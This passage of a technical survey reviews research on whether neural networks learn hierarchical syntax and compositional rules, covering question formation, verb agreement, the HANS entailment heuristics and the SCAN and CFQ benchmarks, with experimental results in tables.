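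The loss also matters. McCoy and colleagues had used a sequence-to-sequence loss, which covers only the output. A language-modelling loss treats the input and output as one text and trains the network to predict every token in it. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, this loss covers 21 tokens, counting punctuation and the task marker, instead of only the question's 10.

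*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences. Two of the objectives are described above. A third asked only for the correct auxiliary or other key word, and a fourth asked the network to fill in gaps. The fifth, prefix language modelling, used the same single network as language modelling but computed the loss only on the output. Almost all the networks scored close to 100% on held-out data, but only language modelling gave high scores on the harder splits of all five tasks. Its average on English questions was about 75% over five seeds, with some runs at 100%.

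A GRU also followed the hierarchical rule on questions when trained by language modelling, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence loss. A recurrent network can therefore learn this rule for questions without parse trees. Ahuja and colleagues did not repeat the GRU experiment on tense, where McCoy and colleagues' ordinary networks had done worst.

Ahuja and colleagues suspect that sentence structure helps a network predict whole sentences, even though the linear rule is enough to predict the first word of a question. This benefit may come from the copying examples. A network trained with the sequence-to-sequence loss can copy a sentence word for word without learning any grammar, but a language model must also predict the words of the original sentence, including an auxiliary that agrees with a subject several words back. This cannot be the whole explanation, because prefix language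 modelling doesn't train a network to predict the original sentence, yet a 12-layer Transformer trained that way reached 100% on the harder questions in three of five runs.

### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues then searched for the two rules inside a single Transformer. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which are separate units with their own attention weights, for a total of 48. They trained a set of switches that turned heads on or off while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

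After 15,000 training steps, the full network scored 30% on the harder questions. Ahuja and colleagues used 100 examples from the harder split to choose which heads to keep, and the remaining network scored 100%. They then chose heads that fitted the training data but got those 100 examples wrong. The network with only those heads scored 0% on the harder split but still scored 100% on held-out data. The same search in randomly initialised networks found neither rule, so choosing heads alone did not create them.

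Ahuja and colleagues could first find the linear subnetwork after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both subnetworks remained for most of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

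At 9,000 steps, the network contained parts that could apply the hierarchical rule, but its output mostly followed the linear one. This partly supports the explanation that a network can learn a rule and fail to apply it. The obstacle was a competing procedure inside the network, and changing the sentence length or the stop symbol would not remove it. The finding may not hold for every Transformer. The search usually found neither rule in networks with one head per layer, which scored about 70% on the harder split.

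### Why the hierarchical rule can be the simpler one

Ahuja and colleagues argue that moving the first auxiliary stops looking simpler than finding the main verb when a learner has to account for whole sentences. They argue this using a simplified agreement task, in which a network reads "my zebra by the yaks" and must give *swims* a higher probability than *swim*.

1. They wrote two grammars by hand. A context-free grammar builds sentences from phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. A regular grammar builds sentences from left to right and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun.
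2. They kept only the sentence types that both grammars can produce. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. One training set had 120 types, including some with relative clauses, and the other had only 12.
3. They scored each grammar $G$ on the data $D$ with Bayes' rule,
$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G).$$
The likelihood $p(D \mid G)$ is high if the grammar gives high probability to the sentence types that occur. The prior $p(G)$ is high if the grammar is simple. In their main calculation, each extra phrase symbol halves one factor of the prior, and its replacement rules lower the prior further.
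4. They trained Transformers on sentences of the same types and checked whether the networks followed the grammar with the highest score.

For comparison, they scored a grammar that lists every training type and one that lets any word category follow any other. The table gives logarithms, so values closer to zero are better. The total is the sum of simplicity and fit.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
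|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular (linear) | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the regular grammar scores 23 units better than the context-free grammar on fit to the data but 252 units worse on simplicity, because it needs 63 replacement rules rather than 38. A context-free grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, whereas a regular grammar has to describe it separately in each place. With only 12 types, there is too little structure to reuse, and the any-order grammar scores best.

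The Transformers' behaviour matched these scores. Those trained on 120 types got the main verb right close to 100% of the time on the harder split, while those trained on 12 got it right about 50% of the time, which shows no preference for either rule. A model that made verbs agree with the first noun would also get the main verb right every time, so Ahuja and colleagues checked all the verbs in each sentence. Such a model would get every verb right in 33% of sentences, and the Transformers did substantially better.

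The argument resembles Yang and colleagues' analysis of a learner that always picks the shortest description that fits, except that here the shorter description gives the correct rule. The evidence for the argument is limited. Ahuja and colleagues compared only two datasets, and they claim a correlation without showing that the networks contain anything like these grammars. They also did not extend the calculation to question formation, which would need grammars for pairs of sentences. Qin and colleagues object that the argument does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears so late or why some runs never settle on it. A learner that preferred the simpler grammar should find it in every run.

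### What centre-embedded sentences teach

Qin and colleagues looked in the training data for the cause of these differences. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause comes in the middle of the main clause, between *unicorn* and *does move*, which linguists call centre embedding. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end, which makes the sentence right-branching.

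In such a right-branching sentence, the subject stands next to its verb, so a network can predict the form of the auxiliary from the noun just before it. Centre embedding puts a clause between the subject and its verb. This clause can vary in length and contain its own verb, so the network must retain the main subject while processing it. The problem resembles matching nested brackets. A procedure based on short word sequences needs a separate pattern for each kind of interruption, whereas a tree represents a subject such as "my unicorn who doesn't sing" as one noun phrase, whatever its length.

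Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples and changed only the sentences to be copied. They trained Transformers as language models on each version of the data, with 50 random seeds per version, and every run scored 100% on held-out questions. When all the copied sentences had centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule on the harder split. When the copied sentences were all right-branching, or there were no copying examples, none of the 50 runs learned that rule. The copying examples never show how to turn a centre-embedded sentence into a question, so the networks must have applied something they learned from predicting or copying such sentences.

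The runs without centre-embedded sentences did not learn the linear rule either. With only right-branching sentences to copy, accuracy on the harder split was about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't*. When Qin and colleagues made 1% of the copied sentences centre-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%. These networks had seen enough clauses attached to subjects to treat them consistently, but they did so by applying the linear rule.

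In the tense task, the transformation examples can include centre-embedded sentences, because the two rules agree whenever the nouns have the same number. Qin and colleagues varied the share of these sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most runs scored below chance on the harder right-branching sentences and around chance on the centre-embedded ones. By 50%, most runs succeeded on both kinds.

### Runs that never settle

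Qin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of copied sentence in five proportions and trained 50 runs on each mixture. They measured the stability of a run by its total variation,

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}|,$$

where $Acc_t$ is the accuracy on the harder split at checkpoint $t$, $T$ is the set of checkpoints, and consecutive checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart. A run whose accuracy hardly changes has a total variation near zero.

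Every stable run ended with either 100% or 0% accuracy on the harder split. When nearly all the copied sentences were of one kind, most runs settled on the corresponding rule. When 10% were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%. Many more runs never settled, and their accuracy on the harder split swung throughout training. Their training loss and held-out accuracy stayed steady, so neither could be used to detect the swings.

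Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the training data that favour different rules. Without such competition, their networks learned one rule directly. This would explain why networks trained on the original data, which contain both kinds of sentence, improve late and unevenly. Ahuja and colleagues' average of 75% may also include runs that follow the linear rule or switch between rules.

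Ordinary text can also teach a preference for the hierarchical rule. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) took Transformers that had learned to fill gaps in large amounts of text and trained them further on questions that fit both rules. Held-out accuracy generally reached 100% by the first check, after 500 steps, and stayed there. Accuracy on the harder split varied widely between models, and adding layers improved it much more than making the layers wider.

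Mueller and Linzen also found that speech directed at children produced the hierarchical preference with about a tenth as much text as web pages or Wikipedia required. This fits poorly with the idea that the preference depends on complex sentences, since speech to children is simpler and probably contains less centre embedding. Qin and colleagues used artificial sentences and changed one property at a time, so their results show that centre embedding can produce the preference but don't rule out other causes.

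### Adding a stack without supplying the trees

McCoy and colleagues' best network needed a correct parse of every sentence. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, instead gave networks a stack and let them learn to use it, as Bernardy had done in work on brackets.

An ordinary stack either adds an item or does not, so gradient-based training has no gradual change to follow. One of their designs therefore blends the possible outcomes. If the network gives 70% to adding an item, 20% to doing nothing and 10% to removing one, the new top of the stack is 0.7 times the new item, 0.2 times the old top and 0.1 times the item below it, added together. Their second design, the nondeterministic stack, keeps a weighted record of all possible sequences of stack operations, so it can hold several analyses of a sentence open until later words favour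 one.

DuSell and Cotterell trained small language models of about 200,000 weights, stopping once performance on held-out data no longer improved. On the harder questions, a Transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer had a 32% probability of producing the exact correct sentence when its words were sampled at random according to its own predictions. That figure is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The same Transformer without a stack scored 0.5%. Earlier networks had typically scored 0%, though McCoy and colleagues' tree-based network scored 69%.

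The stack improved first-word accuracy much less, from 65% to 73%. The plain Transformer often began with the right auxiliary but almost never finished the sentence correctly. Its complete outputs matched the linear rule 11% of the time, far more often than the hierarchical one. First-word accuracy can therefore overstate how well a network applies the hierarchical rule, because the network must also keep the relative clause intact and remove the main auxiliary from its original position.

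On a version of the tense task that used *do* and *does*, the stack raised accuracy from 15% to 48%, but the linear answer remained more common, at 52%. The stack made the hierarchical rule easier to learn but did not make it the more common choice on both tasks. With or without a stack, the LSTMs and simple recurrent networks failed even the held-out test for questions. DuSell and Cotterell attribute this failure to the networks having to copy the whole sentence through a fixed-size memory.

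### Following the wrong rule is not memorising

The linear rule is a heuristic for English because it works only when the main verb's auxiliary is the first one in the sentence. But it gives a definite answer for sentences the network has never seen, and a network that scores 0% on the harder split applies it to every sentence there. To test how applying the rule differs from memorising, Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct syntax trees among the copied sentences. Sentences with the same tree differ only in their words.

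The first experiments used only centre-embedded sentences for copying. With fewer than five distinct syntax trees, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. A network that had seen a single centre-embedded tree applied the hierarchical rule when forming questions from sentences with that tree or a similar one. On very different trees it scored about 25%, roughly the level of random guessing. With 5 to 20 trees, training became unstable, and with at least 50 the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

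Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with data that favoured the linear rule. In this data, 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, and they varied the number of trees among the remaining 1%. Again, the networks memorised with few trees and became unstable with more. With many trees, they settled on the linear rule and applied it throughout the harder split. Variety therefore stopped the networks from memorising, but they learned whichever rule the data favoured, even when it was wrong for English.

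## Sentences where a surface cue misleads: verb agreement and entailment

Unlike the artificial data for question formation, ordinary text contains sentences on which a grammatical rule and a cruder one give different results. These sentences are rare, so a network might learn the grammatical rule from them or ignore them.

Verb agreement, which the tense task also relied on, offers a simple test. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer. Linguists call *cabinet* an attractor because it stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in a Wikipedia sample had no attractors, and only 0.25% had three or more.

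### An LSTM that predicts the verb's number

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences and trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict from the words before the verb whether the verb was singular or plural. They used 9% of the sentences for training and 90% for testing, so that even rare constructions would appear often enough to measure. For the harder test, they selected held-out sentences by number of attractors. These sentences are rare in the training distribution but still belong to it.

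For comparison, they trained LSTMs that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order. The table gives error rates, and the ranges for the noun-only networks cover two versions, one with pronouns and names and one without.

| Test sentences | All words | Nouns only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83% | 4.2–4.5% |
| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 5.4–6.5% | 40–46.4% |
| Four attractors and no other nouns in between | 17.6% | up to 84% |

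The noun-only networks were right about 95% of the time overall, even though their input left out most of the grammatical information. Sentences with three or more attractors are so rare that getting every one of them wrong would lower a network's overall accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

When no noun came between subject and verb, accuracy hardly fell as the gap grew to 15 words. A network that always made the verb agree with the most recent noun would have failed every sentence in the table's second row. This one got about 94% of them right, so it had learned more than that heuristic.

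However, the model's accuracy depended on small words such as *that*, although the agreement rule is the same with or without them. Among sentences with a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause introduced by a word such as *that*, and 25% when that word was omitted, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

Linzen and colleagues also looked at individual hidden units. One unit tracked the grammatical number of *toys* after "the toys of the boy", but switched to that of *boy* after "the toys that the boy", where the next verb belongs to *boy*. In the longer phrase "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the effect of *that* on this unit gradually faded, and the network predicted the wrong number for the verb. Another unit still encoded that the network was inside a relative clause, so the information was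 available but did not determine the prediction. This is only one example, but it suggests that the network may have learned the rule and failed to apply it.

Training only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb reduced the error rate on sentences with one attractor from 4.1% to 3.0%, and slightly reduced it on sentences with more. A network trained as a language model did much worse, making errors on 6.78% of sentences overall and performing worse than chance on the hardest ones. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training a network to predict words was not enough to teach it agreement.

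### Agreement in nonsense sentences

A network can also get agreement right by using meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it can link the verb to *dogs* because neighbourhoods do not bark. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* by replacing every content word with a random word of the same category and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

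They trained LSTMs as language models on Wikipedia text in four languages. In each test item, at least three words separated the two words that had to agree. A network passed an item if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the form with the wrong number. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
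| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| LSTM that sees five words, nonsense | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones. The Italian LSTM scored within three points of them on both, and its accuracy dropped by about as much on the nonsense sentences. This is good evidence that the networks had learned some syntax, because neither meaning nor frequent word sequences could have produced these scores.

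The results in the third row need some caution. In Russian, a network given only five words did almost as well as one with no such limit, so most of that score did not depend on information from a distant word. The English result comes from only 41 original sentences and two constructions. In the construction with an embedded clause, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when the sentences were made nonsensical.

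Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English network on Linzen and colleagues' sentences. It did much better than the earlier language model and nearly as well as the network trained specifically on agreement. Training a network to predict words can therefore teach it agreement after all. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the improvement to careful tuning but did not establish which difference between the two language models caused it.

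*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes the suggestion that such networks use a different heuristic and give every verb the number of the first noun, a rule that would work equally well on nonsense. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that LSTMs also did poorly on sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims". The first noun gives the right answer there, so this heuristic cannot be the whole explanation.

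Among Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs, those that predicted held-out text better also did better on verb agreement. This relationship did not hold in a comparison between architectures. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* describes an attention-only model that predicted the average word better than a recurrent network but made three times as many agreement errors on sentences with four attractors.

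These figures are out of date. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, was nearly perfect on the agreement test and showed no noticeable decline on sentences with several attractors.

### When familiar cues conflict

An LSTM whose errors increase gradually with each attractor behaves more as if the subject and the nearer nouns each contributed evidence than as if it followed either the rule or the nearest-noun heuristic. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) proposes a formula for combining cues in this way. It studies contexts whose last word is common but very unlikely after the words before it, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate".

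Let $L$ be the last word and $G$ all the words before it. A network could ignore $G$ and predict the next word $x$ from the last word alone, with probability $p(x \mid L)$. Or it could treat the last word as noise and average over the words $v$ that might have stood in its place:

$$p(x \mid G) = \sum_v p(x \mid G, v)\, p(v \mid G).$$

Bau and Andreas found that a weighted product of the two predicted the networks' behaviour best:

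$$\tilde{p}(x \mid G, L) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(x \mid G)^{\lambda_1}\, p(x \mid L)^{\lambda_2}.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one cue makes a word almost impossible, the product stays small even if the other cue makes that word likely.

They did not test agreement, but an example with invented numbers shows how the formula could give either the right or the wrong verb after "The keys to the cabinet", depending on the weights. Suppose the only options are *are* and *is*, that the earlier words give *are* 90%, and that *cabinet* alone gives it 20%. With both weights at 0.5, *are* gets 60%. With 0.3 for the earlier words and 0.7 for *cabinet*, it gets 42%, and the network picks *is*.

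Bau and Andreas trained GRUs and small Transformers on English, Finnish, Mandarin Chinese and artificial regular languages. The last word alone predicted the networks' behaviour well in English and the artificial languages but poorly in Finnish and Chinese, where the earlier words did better. In several cases the combined formula came close to the predictions of a second network trained on the same data from a different random seed. They chose the formula's weights on the same contexts they used to measure its fit, so it looks somewhat better than it is.

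Noise during training also changed the weights slightly. Randomly replacing input words in the artificial languages made the networks rely more on the earlier context, while randomly setting parts of their internal state to zero made them rely more on the last word.

Bau and Andreas also prove that a simple model would behave like this. The model adds up a score for each cue and a score for the pairing, and adding scores multiplies probabilities. An unseen pairing has no score of its own, so only the two cues count. Suppose that on training data each cue alone predicts nearly as well as both together, with an average difference below $\epsilon$. If training penalises large weights with strength $\mu$, the model's probabilities differ from the product formula's by less than

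$$e^{4\epsilon/\mu} - 1.$$

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about $0.17\mu$. Bau and Andreas call the result weak and note that the features of a deep network may look quite different.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, applied a related description to ordinary text, using rules that predict the next word from counts in the training data. Each rule uses some of the preceding words and skips others. The best-fitting rule matched the Transformer's top prediction in 79% of cases on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen chose the rule for each case after seeing the Transformer's prediction, so the rules can describe its behaviour but cannot forecast it.

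### Entailment and three heuristics

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set, MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), has 392,702 premise-hypothesis pairs written by crowdworkers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. They defined three heuristics of this kind.

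| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

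The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. The overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, compared with 95% for the constituent heuristic. In about half of the 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those by learning that a negation missing from the hypothesis means contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else.

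McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples each. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a conclusion merely because it sounds odd. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, "non-entailment", which leaves two labels, so guessing scores 50%.

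They tested four models trained on MNLI. One ignored word order, one used an LSTM that read in both directions, and one received a parse tree of each sentence. The fourth was BERT, which was trained on a large amount of text before MNLI. The HANS columns give accuracy for overlap, subsequence and constituent examples, in that order.

| | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
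| No word order | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| LSTM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| Parse trees | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

BERT's average over the six HANS figures is 55%, close to what guessing would give, but BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, so the test is hard for people too. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment and non-entailment examples, though, so these heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

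BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet its success on agreement requires distinguishing subjects from other nouns. McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT probably retained this ability, but that training on MNLI did little to encourage its use in judging entailment. If so, BERT learned a heuristic for the task despite being able to represent the relevant grammar.

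### Adding examples that contradict the heuristics

If the training data caused the failure, training on different data should fix it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to the MNLI training set, about 8% of its size. They built these from the HANS templates and copied none from the test. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, while its score on the ordinary MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

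BERT might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some of them left out. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps, although the added data contained none. But when the only passives in the added data had the answer "non-entailment", BERT scored 0% on passives with the answer "entailment", and the reverse also gave 0%. It had apparently learned a new heuristic that linked passives with one label.

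Results were also mixed on a separate set of sentences, which compared two things and used different vocabulary. The additional training raised accuracy on non-entailment examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The original HANS experiment did not show how much the result depended on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

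| | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap heuristic wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence heuristic wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent heuristic wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. Two equally accurate runs could easily differ by a quarter of a percentage point on a test of 9,815 examples, so much of the 1.2-point range may be due to chance. The 50-point range on overlap examples is far too wide to be due to chance.

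McCoy and colleagues suspect that the training loss has many equally good minima, so small chance differences determine which one a network reaches. Juneja and colleagues later examined the same 100 networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the runs that did relatively well on overlap examples and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss. This suggests that the two groups had found different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

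Picking the run with the best MNLI score therefore reveals almost nothing about how it will treat a misleading overlap. Picking seeds this way may not even help on ordinary data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the same size of BERT on a paraphrase task. The best 15% of runs on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on another. Choosing a run that handles misleading cues requires test examples in which the cue misleads.

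The spread also makes a single run a poor basis for comparing architectures, since an architecture could score higher because of a lucky seed. But none of the 100 BERT runs had learned a general rule for entailment. Even the best run on the overlap examples scored barely above chance, and no run got more than 4% of the misleading passives right.

### Later models

Retraining BERT gives the same result. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 52.4% on HANS over three runs, with 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the overlap, subsequence and constituent examples that contradict the heuristics. The most effective training method that preserved accuracy on entailment raised these three figures to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, though results on the overlap examples still varied widely between runs.

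A newer model does not necessarily do better. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google language model, scored 52.3% on HANS with a few examples in its prompt. A 50% increase in the output of attention heads that help link a word such as *what* to its place in the sentence raised the score to 54.9%. An overall score near 50% cannot show whether Gemma follows the heuristics, as BERT does, or guesses.

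For much larger models, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It removes all the nouns or all the verbs from entailment problems and measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Without verbs they kept 71%, 64% and 50%. These models can often give the expected label for sentences that have lost much of their meaning. But the remaining words sometimes justify the answer, and the models may have been trained on these public examples, so the scores do not show that they would fail on HANS.

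## New combinations of known parts: a held-out verb in SCAN and the CFQ splits

Ordinary text contains so many combinations of words that it is hard to know whether a test sentence combines them in a new way. SCAN avoids this problem with an artificial language small enough to list in full. It has 13 words, which form 20,910 navigation commands, and a network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. There are six actions in all. For example:

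- "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.
- "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP, four times over.

The verbs *walk*, *run*, *look* and *jump* all combine with the other words in the same way.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, usually five times each. When they chose 80% of the commands at random for training, the best LSTM got 99.8% of the rest exactly right. The LSTM that did best across all their experiments reached about 93% accuracy after training on 4% of the commands, and about 54% after training on 2%.

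SCAN's grammar helps explain this success. A command is either one of 102 short phrases, such as "jump around left twice", or two such phrases joined by *and* or *after*, which gives $102 + 2 \times 102^2 = 20{,}910$ commands. A training set of two per cent of the commands has only about 418, but nearly all of them contain two phrases, so each phrase occurs about eight times on average. On a random split, a network therefore mostly has to join two phrases that have each appeared in training.

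### "Jump" and "turn left"

Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing *jump* from the training set except the single word "jump". The other three verbs kept all their combinations. The one-word command made up about 10% of training presentations, so the network had plenty of practice with it. The network was tested on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". They ran the same experiment with "turn left".

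The best network for "turn left" scored 90.3%, while the best for "jump" scored 1.2%. The "turn left" score was higher because LTURN also appears in the outputs of many other commands, including "walk left", so the network had been trained to produce it in the middle of long sequences. In the "jump" experiment, JUMP occurred in training only as a complete one-action output.

"Jump" is also isolated in the network's internal state. Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states for different commands by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine between "run" and "look" was 0.73, while the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Nothing connected "jump" to what the network had learned about using other verbs with *twice*.

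Even when the network succeeded with "turn left", it did not seem to have learned a rule. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left", although someone who understood the longer command would be unlikely to fail on the shorter one.

A single isolated example may be too little evidence that "jump" is a verb like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some composed "jump" commands to the training set. The best network scored 38.3% on the remaining composed commands after training with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. They took this gradual rise as evidence that the network had not learned a rule, since a rule should work for all commands or none.

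### What the held-out verb tests

In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) argued that the "jump" split tests something narrower than composition. A network learns a vector for each word during training. If its vector for "jump" is not like those for the other verbs, it cannot apply what it has learned about verbs to "jump", even if it has learned a lot. The network would then be failing to learn a new word quickly.

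Loula and colleagues removed this difficulty by holding out combinations of words that were each common in training. They used the LSTM that had done best overall in the earlier experiments.

| Missing from training | Examples still in training | Accuracy on the missing commands |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | "walk right", "jump opposite left" | 47.6% |
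| Any verb directly followed by "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% |
| Any verb with "around right" | "walk right", "jump around left" | 2.5% |

The network could extend "around right" from three verbs to a fourth, and in a further experiment training on one verb was nearly enough. But it could not produce "around right" after learning only "around left" and "right". It sometimes replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn. The third row also rules out length as a general explanation, because "jump right" requires a shorter output than many of the training commands do.

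These results weaken the case that the network had learned SCAN's rules and lacked only a good vector for "jump", because accuracy could still be close to zero when every word was familiar. Learning was again gradual. With 64 examples of "around right" using a single verb, the network reached about 70% accuracy on "jump around right", and its accuracy did not peak until 512 examples.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, raised a different objection, about what a good score means. SCAN commands translate almost phrase by phrase, so a network with attention can move along the command and translate each part without tracking what it has already produced. To check this, they removed the connections that feed the decoder its previous output. Accuracy on the random split stayed at 100%, and accuracy on "turn left" rose from 59.1% to 90.8% for a GRU.

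They then reversed the task, so that networks had to recover a command from its actions. Here the earlier output matters, because four left turns can come from either "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and a network that has written "around" must not add "twice". On a random split of this reversed task, which they called NACS, the ordinary GRU scored 99.8% and the one without the connections 51.2%. A high score on SCAN can therefore come from a translation method too simple for many other tasks.

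Bastings and colleagues also found that the original "jump" result depended partly on how Lake and Baroni had trained their networks. They decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution, and their GRU with attention reached 12.5% on "jump". Adding one composed "jump" command to the training data raised this to 58.2%, and adding 32 raised it to 99.6%. On NACS, the same network scored 0% without extra commands and 42.0% with 32. So the near-zero score on SCAN is due more to having too few examples of one word than to an inability to use verbs in new phrases, though this does not explain the failures Loula and colleagues found with familiar words.

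Good results on SCAN do not imply that a network can choose a suitable combination of operations for itself, because a SCAN command already names the actions and their order. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) tests this ability by giving a Transformer two grids of digits, for which it must produce a series of shifts, swaps and rotations that turns one into the other. The largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out problems but 55.3% of problems built so that operations combined or hid one another's effects. The gap remained at lengths covered in training. When the input supplied every operation but the last, accuracy returned to roughly the held-out level.

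### CFQ and compound divergence

The test commands in the "jump" split combine "jump" with other words in new ways, but they also use it alongside other words far more often than the training commands do. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted to keep the parts equally common in training and test, change only their combinations, and measure how large that change was.

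The CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) dataset has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. A typical question is "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?". The network must translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules produced each question.

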